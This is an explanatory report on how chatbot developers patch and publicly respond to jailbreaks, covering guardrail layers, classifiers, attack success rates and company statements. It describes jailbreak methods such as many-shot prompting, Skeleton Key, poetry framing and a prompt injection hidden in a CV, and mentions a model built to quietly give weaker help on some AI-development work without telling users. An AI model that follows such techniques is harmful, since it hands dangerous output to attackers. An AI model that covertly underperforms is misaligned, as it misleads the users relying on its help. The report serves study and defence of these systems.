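# How chatbot developers respond to published jailbreaks: patches, guardrail updates and public statements about limits

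## What is a jailbreak, and what can a developer change once one is published?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot that gets past its guardrails and produces output its developer meant to block, such as working attack code or advice on self-harm. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that a company has trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Guardrails, which companies usually call "safeguards", are the measures that stop the model from giving harmful help.

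Academics, hobbyists and security staff at other firms look for jailbreaks, and many publish what they find. The developer then has to decide what to change and what to say. This report mainly covers OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot) and xAI (Grok). Their options depend on how the product works, because a deployed chatbot has several guardrails and some take far longer to change than others.

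### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and bugs

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. "Direct" means that the attacker is a user typing into the system.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and any victim is someone else. Prompt injection instead works against the user, through instructions hidden in a web page, file or email that the model reads and follows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

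People constantly confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. NIST's terminology also blurs the distinction, because its category of "direct prompt injection", in which a user's text overrides the instructions of the application's builder, includes some jailbreaks. The distinction still matters for repairs. A developer can respond to prompt injection by limiting the model's permissions, so that a model reading strangers' emails cannot operate sensitive tools. Limiting permissions does little against a jailbreak when the harm lies in the text of the answer.

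A jailbreak also differs from an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can usually trace to the code that does the wrong thing. During a jailbreak, all the software may be running exactly as written, and the model still gives an answer that its developers did not want.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for code to break into a hospital's computers and words the request to disguise it. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study of four chatbots, describes the route such a request takes. It passes through the app, then the API (the technical interface that other companies' software also uses to reach the model), and then the model. The answer returns the same way. Each stage can check the text going in and coming out, but all of these checks are optional.

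The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the app places in front of the user's request. It is plain text, so a developer can rewrite it about as fast as someone can draft and test a paragraph, and users will probably notice nothing. The developer can also wrap the user's words in markers and tell the model to treat them with care. These measures take little effort but are fairly weak. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out, most of them rely on the model continuing to follow the added instruction while it reads the attacker's text, and many jailbreaks work by getting the model to stop following such instructions.

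A developer can also change the input classifier, if the chatbot has one. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Changing one means retraining it, which takes much less work than retraining the chatbot's main model. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier, staff rewrote the rules describing forbidden and allowed content, took comments from experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a retrained cybersecurity classifier that the company had ready by June 30, 2026, 18 days after a US government order over a jailbreak report.

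Users do notice classifiers, mostly when one blocks a harmless request (a false positive). *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that Anthropic's new classifier flags routine coding and debugging work more often. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. OpenAI's moderation classifier has shown a similar trade-off. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), researchers applied it to both the input and the output of a model, and refusals rose significantly on XSTest, a test that includes harmless questions resembling harmful ones.

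If the classifier lets the hospital request through, the model's own training has to stop it. In refusal training, developers teach the model to decline harmful requests, largely by rewarding it for doing so on examples. This is the slowest layer to change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for the company's Astra model on OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As this comparison illustrates, such improvements tend to reach the public as part of a new model. Users notice the new version and any other changes in its behaviour.

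An output classifier may then check the model's answer, and users may see the answer stop halfway through. This check helps because a disguised request can still produce a reply that is plainly attack code. In *Layered Input-Output Defense*, the model itself reviewed its answer in a fresh context, without the conversation that led to it, and a refusal replaced anything the review found harmful. The results differed sharply between the two models tested. A developer can retrain an output classifier on much the same timetable as an input classifier. NIST warns that attackers can also fool detection systems like these, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

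Other guardrails apply to individual users. Companies analyse past conversations for signs of misuse and can ban an account or treat it more strictly. OpenAI, for example, has Astra refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. A ban takes effect immediately, without the public hearing of it. But it usually comes after the harmful answer, and the jailbreak still works for other people.

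Finally, a developer can limit who can use the model, how many requests they may send or which settings they may adjust. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer guardrails, for a small number of trusted partners. Access is the only layer where a company can act completely and immediately, by switching the model off, though everyone notices when it does.

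An announced fix may cover only some of the products that use a model. A new filter in the consumer app does not apply to the thousands of other products that use the same model through the API, while a change to the model itself reaches all of them once they move to the new version.

### Why a model cannot be repaired like a program

David C criticises the comparison with SQL injection, a flaw that security staff have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly written website, an attacker can type a database command into a form field, such as the box for a surname, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then cannot treat the text as a command, so programmers don't have to anticipate what attackers will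 type.

A language model has nowhere to enforce a separation between instructions and data, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Jailbreaks are arguably even harder to prevent, because a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop them. Users are supposed to be able to tell a chatbot what to do, so the jailbreaker's text would be on the instructions side. The developer needs to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. That distinction depends on what a request means and often on who is asking, and it isn't marked by punctuation.

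Safety training teaches a model what to refuse from a limited set of examples. NIST calls the resulting weakness "mismatched generalization". A model learns language and skills from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can follow some phrasings that it was never taught to refuse. Blocking the phrases attackers have already used also achieves little, because there are infinite ways to reword an attack, as David C notes of prompt injection. Steel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that, after ordinary safety training, a long enough hostile prompt can still draw out any behaviour the model is capable of.

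A patch to a chatbot is any change made after a report to stop the reported technique from working. It may leave close variants untouched, whereas a software patch can remove the faulty line of code. Developers still use regression tests, a useful practice from software engineering. OpenAI retries jailbreaks from earlier testing on each new set of guardrails to make sure they still fail. This can catch old jailbreaks that have started working again, but it cannot show that a reworded version of the same attack would also fail.

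Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, but developers have a good deal of control over how much it costs an attacker to find one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking four leading models and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed.

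### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

Testers differ on how many harmful requests a jailbreak must unblock to count as universal. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic describes a prompt that unblocks "a wide range of harmful behaviors" and gives no percentage. A technique that worked on 60% of requests would not be universal by FAR.AI's definition, but it might be by Anthropic's. The meaning of a company's announcement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of its model therefore depends on the definition it uses.

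Anthropic also recognises minor jailbreaks. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets only those requests through. The company put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this group. The category makes sense because a user can get past a filter without obtaining anything dangerous, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which does the classifying. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the finding that triggered the government's action "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

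The fix for a jailbreak depends partly on how many behaviours it unlocks. If it unlocks only one, a developer can train a classifier to catch that behaviour, but for a universal jailbreak the classifier has to detect the technique itself, whatever the topic. Some jailbreaks are also what NIST calls transferable, meaning they work on models other than the one they were found on. Publishing one of these can leave several companies with the same problem.

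### Attack success rate

The usual measure of how well guardrails hold is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output under a stated test and scoring rule. Steel and colleagues ran 420 attacks, each a conversation of several turns in which one model tried to lead a chatbot towards harmful content. Of these, 145 succeeded:

145 ÷ 420 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

A figure like this depends heavily on the scoring rule. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as a success at 0.75 or above. To reach that score, an answer had to contain no refusal and be rated at least 4 out of 5 for being convincing and at least 4 out of 5 for being specific. A looser rule would have counted half-helpful answers as successes and raised the success rate.

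The 35% average also combines very different rates, including 2% for Anthropic's Haiku model, reached through the API, and 67% for Google's Gemini app. The rate was 38% for ChatGPT's app and 62% for its API. The app's extra guardrails may explain its lower rate, but the app was also mostly serving a different model, and Steel and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

Low success rates also need careful interpretation because attackers can try again. If a technique works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Account monitoring can lower the attacker's chances, because a company may notice fifty suspicious requests from one account.

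### The possible responses

A developer that learns of a jailbreak from a report or the news can repair the problem so that the technique stops working. If the finder practises coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed time, the repair may come before the public hears about the jailbreak. A partial repair makes the technique work less often, or stops it in one product but not in another.

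The developer can also dispute the report. Shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A developer can also accept the behaviour as a known limit. Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, and publishes those prompts itself. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks also allows for harmful ones that have no near-term fix because they exploit a fundamental ability of the model.

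The remaining response is to publish nothing, so outsiders who want to know whether anything has changed have to try the jailbreak again.

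## What do companies say when a jailbreak is published?

Companies often reply publicly without making clear which of these responses they have chosen. Their replies since 2023 fall into roughly five kinds. A spokesperson may assure reporters in general terms that work continues. A company that discovered the attack itself may announce it together with a fix. Others dispute the finding, take down whatever carried the jailbreak, or don't answer the press.

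### Three replies to one attack, July 2023

On July 27, 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published a report on automated jailbreaks. Their software used freely downloadable models to search for strings of characters that would make a chatbot answer a forbidden request. The method also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini.

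Metz (2023), in The New York Times, printed short replies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which researchers had told about their jailbreak methods earlier that week. Michael Sellitto, then Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI said the company appreciated the disclosure and was "consistently working on making our models more robust against adversarial attacks". Elijah Lawal of Google said Bard already had important guardrails, "like the ones posited by this research", which Google would "continue to improve over time".

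Anthropic came closest to admitting a weakness. Wong did not say whether the attack worked on ChatGPT. Lawal talked about guardrails that Bard already had, but it is unclear which ones he meant, because the researchers had said they knew of no way to stop all attacks of this kind. All three companies promised further work, but in the statements Metz printed, none gave a date or a way to measure progress, and none said whether the strings in the research paper still worked.

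The companies could block those strings, Metz noted, and the researchers had withheld some strings to limit misuse. But Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, pointed out that attackers could quickly generate as many new ones as they wanted.

The replies also did not show how differently the models had performed. According to SC Magazine, the researchers' success rates were up to 84% for the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, 66% for Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Claude. Anthropic, whose model had by far the lowest rate, had made the plainest admission. Perhaps a developer with a low rate finds it easier to be candid, though three short statements are weak evidence for that.

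Google gave SC Magazine a longer answer. A spokesperson said the company kept adjusting its "Bard Safety Classifier", had a red team looking for new prompts that got past Bard's rules, and used training methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to revise its answers according to written principles. This was more useful than the reply in the Times because it named parts of the system that a reporter could ask about later. The spokesperson also called the problem "an issue across LLMs" (large language models). DailyAI's *New study reveals how easy it is to ‘jailbreak’ public AI models* (2023) quotes the same sentence from Google's reply to Insider, so it was evidently a prepared statement.

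DailyAI also has a fuller statement from Anthropic, which said it was experimenting with stronger guardrails in the model and "investigating additional layers of defense". Readers could not tell from this description of research whether Claude had changed.

Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also researched AI security at Google, sounded more worried than the company did. He called the paper "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its guardrails.

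### When a developer publishes the attack itself

Developers say much more when they discover the jailbreak themselves. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published on April 2, 2024, described a jailbreak that fills a very long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It worked on Claude and on other companies' models. Before publishing, Anthropic shared the details confidentially with academics and competing developers and added some defences to its own systems.

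Anthropic reported which defences failed and which worked against many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt includes many examples of a chatbot answering harmful questions. Training the model to refuse these prompts only meant that attackers needed more examples to get harmful answers. Checking and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Limiting how much text Claude accepts would have stopped the attack entirely, but Anthropic did not want to take long inputs away from users.

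Even in this announcement, Anthropic did not say which defences were running on Claude, and it was still studying how much the prompt-based ones reduced the model's usefulness. The 2% figure is therefore one technique's result in a test, and may not apply to the product people were using that day.

The company gave four reasons for publishing. It wanted other researchers to help find a fix, and it hoped to encourage developers to share such discoveries openly. It also thought the attack was simple enough that someone else would soon find it. Finally, it judged that the models of 2024 did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

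The last reason has since weakened. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". A company that accepted the 2024 argument could reasonably publish less about an attack on a 2026 model.

In June 2024, Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* described an attack that persuades a model to give forbidden answers with a warning instead of refusing. When Microsoft tested the attack in April and May, it worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. OpenAI's GPT-4 mostly resisted, except when the attacker could put the request in the system message, which most apps do not let users edit.

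Microsoft told the affected companies about the attack before publishing its post. It had also updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and set up Prompt Shields, an input filter on its Azure cloud service, to detect and block the attack. Much of the post addresses customers who build their own products on Azure. Some of the protection depended on their settings, so Microsoft advised them to choose the strictest filter threshold. The advice also promoted several Microsoft products.

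Microsoft gave no success rate for the Skeleton Key attack from before or after its fixes. It said the Copilot update would "mitigate the impact" of the attack, which could mean anything from a small reduction to a complete block. It named seven vulnerable models from other developers but did not report how Copilot had performed. It did make outside checks easier by adding the attack to PyRIT, a tool customers can use to red-team their own systems.

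Microsoft also shared its technical findings on Crescendo, another jailbreak its researchers discovered, with other developers and left each to decide what to do. The July 2023 replies can't fairly be compared with these announcements in every respect, because the companies had a few days to respond, while a company that publishes its own attack chooses the date and can wait until it has a fix to announce.

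### "Not a jailbreak"

In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a claimed jailbreak of its Fable 5 model by arguing that it was not a jailbreak. Shortly after the model's launch on June 9, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaks, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny reported using several AI agents in the attack and getting useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence consisted of screenshots and a text that Pliny presented as Fable 5's system prompt.

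An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core guardrails and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which the company described as a long-standing limitation of nearly all language models. Anthropic added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

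Pliny and Anthropic could both be partly right, because refusals and classifiers are separate guardrails. In the launch post, Anthropic said that Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). It did not list psychological manipulation. If a user talks the model out of refusing to help manipulate someone, Pliny can fairly say that a guardrail failed, and Anthropic would still be right that its classifiers were not bypassed.

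A classifier is supposed to block attack code even if the model would write it. If Fable 5 had produced dangerous code, Anthropic's defence would have failed. If the cybersecurity screenshots contained only textbook material, there may have been nothing for the classifier to block. When a classifier does block a request, Opus 4.8 takes over, which might explain the outputs that Anthropic attributed to another model. SecurityWeek does not report which model produced them.

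Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) argues that such disputes arise because companies typically use "jailbreak" to mean a complete and reliable bypass of every safety filter, while researchers use it for any method that produces restricted output, even occasionally. This explains much of the disagreement, but it makes Anthropic's use of the term look more consistent than it was. In its 2024 announcement, Anthropic called its long-prompt technique a jailbreak because it overrode the model's safety training, with no classifier involved. By that standard, coaxing Fable 5 past its refusals would count too. Only three weeks after the launch, Anthropic also set out a category of minor jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires meaningful help towards a bioweapon.

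Others used the word "jailbreak" more loosely. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, described the guardrails against creating cyberattacks and said "that restriction was bypassed within days", which Anthropic would have disputed.

Pliny's claim did not refute Anthropic's statements at the launch, which stopped short of saying that nobody could jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had said that an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It had also said that an unnamed partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 complied with none. Each of those requests was a single message with a single answer, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a longer attack by several agents. Anthropic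 had also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

Anthropic's most important claim in reply was that a wider review of recent usage had found nobody getting past the guardrails to obtain dangerous content. The company could do this review because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, but outsiders cannot see those conversations. Daily Security Review noted that neither side had released a full technical record and that nobody had independently verified either account. On the public evidence, Pliny probably got past some refusals, but nobody has shown that the classifiers failed.

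Anthropic could have said that the technique beat the model's refusals but not its classifiers, which is close to what its spokesperson explained, without arguing about whether this was a "real" jailbreak. It came closer to this a few days later, when it responded to the order that took the model offline. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it said the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had yielded harmless responses or "minor findings". A dispute over severity is easier to settle than one over definitions, because testers can check whether weaker models give the same help.

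### A press statement, a takedown and no reply

In May 2026, nearly three years after the Carnegie Mellon report, Metz and Hsu's New York Times article *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* described how researchers in Italy got past the guardrails of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry. Anthropic's Paruul Maheshwary, the only company spokesperson the article quotes by name, said that Claude's protections "consist of many layers designed to work together" and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others".

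The statement is about Claude's design in general. Maheshwary did not say whether the poems worked on Claude or whether Anthropic had changed anything because of them. The quoted statement also did not address another finding in the article, a still-unpatched way around Claude's guardrails that the security firm LayerX had reported weeks earlier.

The article also reports that the companies say they monitor their systems and ban accounts that break the rules. Through such monitoring, Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. This is evidence that monitoring can catch what earlier safeguards miss, but those safeguards had let the hackers get far enough to attempt intrusions.

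Sometimes a company responds by taking the jailbreak down. In *One Key to Rule Them All*, Tangermann recounts that a hacker announced a "Godmode" jailbreak of ChatGPT in 2024 and OpenAI shut it down within hours. Anyone can confirm a takedown by trying to use what was removed, but it is harder to find out whether the same method still works when someone else sets it up.

Companies may also say nothing, at least to a particular publication. SC Magazine asked OpenAI and Meta for comment on the July 2023 attack and printed no reply from either. OpenAI had answered the Times, so its absence from one article doesn't show a policy of silence. Meta is a clearer example of a company not addressing an attack. The researchers had also shared their findings with Meta, and its Llama model was among those they attacked, but the only position Metz attributed to the company was its general argument that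 releasing models openly speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks.

### Which statements can outsiders check?

Some of these statements would be false if the guardrails performed badly. Others would remain true whatever happened.

| Statement | Company and date | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks are "an issue across LLMs" | Google, July 2023 | Leading models that resist jailbreaks completely |
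| Guardrails will "continue to improve over time" | Google, July 2023 | Very little, without a stated test and date |
| "Consistently working on" more robust models | OpenAI, July 2023 | Evidence that nobody was working on it |
| One technique cut attack success from 61% to 2% | Anthropic, April 2024 | A repeat of the same test with a different result |
| "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others" | Anthropic, May 2026 | One technique that gets past every layer |
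| A new classifier blocks the reported technique in "over 99%" of cases | Anthropic, June 2026 | Repeated attempts with that technique |

Google was right that the problem was "an issue across LLMs", but the phrase wrongly suggests that the companies were all in much the same position, nor does it excuse a company whose product is much more vulnerable than others. In the study Google was answering, the success rate was about thirty times higher for PaLM 2 than for Claude. Three years later, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still found hundredfold differences in the cost of jailbreaking leading models.

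"Continue to improve" describes an intention. If Google had added one filter in August 2023 and attackers had found ten new jailbreaks in September, the guardrails would have improved in one sense, but Bard might still have become easier to misuse. To make the phrase testable, a company would have to name an attack and report its success rate before and after a change, as Anthropic did in 2024.

"Many layers" is the most interesting of these phrases, because it combines a fact about design with a suggestion about safety. A jailbreak that talks the model out of refusing does not switch off a separate classifier, so in that sense Maheshwary was correct. What matters to the public is whether a harmful answer gets through all the layers, and this depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10% of disguised harmful requests and its classifier also misses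 10%. If the failures are unrelated, only 1% get through:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

If both layers fail on the same requests, 10% still get through and the second layer adds no protection. The number of layers doesn't show how much their failures overlap. To find out, someone has to attack the complete product and report how often it gives a harmful answer.

Even checkable statements have limits. Only someone who has the reported technique can test the "over 99%" figure, which applies only to that technique. Fable 5's perfect score on cybersecurity requests came from an anonymous partner, so readers cannot ask how it ran the test. Still, a later tester could contradict either claim, unlike a promise to keep improving.

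### The case for short replies

Companies have good reasons to say little on the day somebody publishes a jailbreak. If they confirm that a technique works, attackers learn it is worth their time, and explaining why a classifier missed it may help attackers find the next one. The Carnegie Mellon researchers withheld some of their strings for a similar reason. Metz and Hsu report that some people also keep new jailbreaks secret so that companies will not block them.

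Staff may also not have answers yet, because they have to reproduce the attack, work out which products it affects and check that a fix does not block too many ordinary users. A spokesperson who announces a complete fix on the first day may well have to retract the claim.

These reasons justify a vague first reply better than they justify never following it up. Once a technique is public, a company gives attackers little help by saying when it changed its guardrails, which products the change covers and how often the published attack still succeeds. Anthropic published a success rate in 2024 without revealing its filter's rules. Commercial motives may explain some of the vagueness. SC Magazine argued in 2023 that the companies' responses seemed to be as much about protecting their reputations as about finding a lasting solution. That is hard to prove from the statements alone, since security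 teams and publicity teams would often choose the same cautious wording.

Keeping a guardrail secret caused problems for Anthropic in the week it launched Fable 5, although the guardrail was unrelated to jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reported that the model was designed to give less effective help with some work on developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that the restriction avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. It then decided to make the guardrail visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

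## How is a jailbreak patched, and what does the patch cost?

To patch a jailbreak, a developer's staff reproduce the reported attack, work out which guardrail failed and produce variants of the attack. They then make a change, test it and release it. Almost any change also affects users who weren't attempting a jailbreak, so much of the work goes into limiting how many harmless requests the patch blocks.

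### From the report to the release

Staff have to run each reported prompt several times on the live product, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They also have to check whether the answers are harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which Anthropic offered to pay outsiders for finding flaws in a prototype guardrail. The highest-scoring entries mostly reworded the forbidden questions to look innocent or drew very long answers that gained points through their length. Many of those answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested.

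The developer next has to identify which layer failed. One entry in the same bounty looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful answers and a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the software meant to act on its decision.

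After changing a guardrail, staff need to test it on one set of attacks and another of harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping regression tests for known types of jailbreak, since a new version can be better on average but much worse against one type. They also recommend testing on real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a shadow deployment, running a new classifier on live conversations and recording what it would block without letting it block anything.

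Guardrail updates can reach some customers before others. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it released the new version first on its own apps and developer platform, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait. For a time, the same question could be handled differently depending on where the customer had bought access.

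### A thousand variants from one example

A report usually contains a handful of prompts, and a classifier trained only on those will probably miss the next rewording. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. They suggested that a developer could watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to, instead of trying to build a guardrail that resists everything.

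The researchers tested the idea on six kinds of attack, including Skeleton Key, Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking. For each kind, they gave another language model one successful example and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. They called this "jailbreak proliferation" and made 1,000 attempts per kind. They then used the results to adapt five defences, which they tested against fresh attacks of the same kinds and altered versions, such as a message in a different code.

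Retraining an input classifier worked best. Averaged over three chatbot models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for the altered versions. The classifier let through about 12% of attacks across both test sets when it was retrained without the generated variants, and about 1.3% when it was retrained with the full number of variants.

A filter that blocked text patterns also reduced the success of close copies more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect once the attacks changed. A third defence added a short protective text to the user's prompt. It beat the filter and the classifier when no variants were available, but barely improved as variants were added. This suggests using the protective text as a stopgap while the classifier is in training.

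All five defences blocked more harmless requests than before, though the retrained classifier blocked only a few more. Peng and colleagues warn that this result may make the retrained classifier look better than it is, because the original had probably never been trained on the kind of everyday traffic they used for the test.

The method also depends on conditions that a developer can't always meet. Someone has to notice the jailbreak first, and the experiment assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer after sending it. Fixing a jailbreak after it has been used is a reasonable plan if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but a poor one if a single answer can do serious damage. An attacker who knows how the company generates its variants might also design a jailbreak that they don't cover.

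Several of the researchers later worked on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since organised staff to fix jailbreaks quickly. OpenAI has a round-the-clock "rapid-response program" to investigate new findings, and Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. Anthropic's classifier for the June 2026 report on Fable 5 was also a repair based on one reported technique, but Anthropic did not say in its account whether it used generated variants.

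### Comparing the possible changes

| Change | Speed | Breadth | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase or pattern | Very fast | Close copies of the attack | Blocks harmless text that contains the pattern |
| Edit the system prompt | Very fast | Uncertain, since the model may stop following it | Can alter answers to unrelated requests |
| Retrain refusals | Slow, usually with a new model | Potentially every topic, but unreliable | Can alter the model's behaviour generally |
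| Retrain a safety classifier | Weeks, in Anthropic's 2026 cases | Most attacks in the domain it covers | False positives and computing cost |
| Limit a product feature | Fast, unless customers depend on it | Every attack that needs the feature | Honest users lose the feature too |
| Suspend an account | Immediate | One account | May hit an innocent user, and the jailbreak still works |

Retraining a model to refuse a jailbreak may not protect it against other forms of the attack, even though this looks like the most thorough repair because it changes the model itself. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but the refusals didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to classifiers. OpenAI's higher refusal rate for Astra shows that newer training can do better, at least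 on the company's own tests.

Limiting a feature can be very effective against an attack that needs it, but customers may have built products around the feature. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, gives an example from rivals' attempts to distill Claude. A well-known technique required users to edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping Claude's record of its reasoning. Anthropic removed that option for new developer accounts, but existing accounts keep it until later models because the change will break some customers' software. Until then, anyone who already had an account can still use the technique. Suspending accounts would have been a weak alternative, since distillers often use thousands of fake ones.

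### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the system, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic uses the rules in the constitution to produce synthetic training data, which a language model writes instead of users. A model without safety training writes requests on each topic the rules cover, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating and rewording these, and by putting them into the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifier on all these examples and on ordinary harmless conversations. If a new kind of misuse appears, staff can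 add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for thousands of real cases.

When Sharma and colleagues left out the training examples generated from the rules about harmless content, the classifier caught far fewer attacks at the same false positive rate. Without examples of legitimate chemistry, it was worse at distinguishing harmless content from harmful content. Early experiments also suggested that developers could reduce false positives by finding topics the classifier blocks too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining it.

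The first system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier estimated after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop an answer partway through. In a test on blocked attacks, it stopped the answer too late in only about 1% of cases.

Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The 86% doesn't measure how often Claude normally helped with such requests, because the researchers built the set from techniques known to work and removed prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. Still, the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that the model's own training missed.

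The bug bounty result and the 4.4% figure come from different systems. In the bug bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but they were attacking the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The 4.4% figure comes from a more practical version that had faced only automated attacks at that point. In a public challenge in February 2025, one team did find a universal jailbreak.

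The practical version needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations. The second figure comes from a sample of 5,000, so it represents about 19 conversations, and Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations. They also blocked 26% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but only 1.5% on MMLU, an easier exam. An average over all users can hide the fact that a guardrail makes a product much less useful for one profession.

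### A million conversations

Harmful requests are rare, so even a fairly accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and one in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest:

Harmful conversations: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

Caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95, leaving 5 missed

Wrongly blocked: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

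Of roughly 5,095 blocked conversations, 95 are harmful, or about one in 54.

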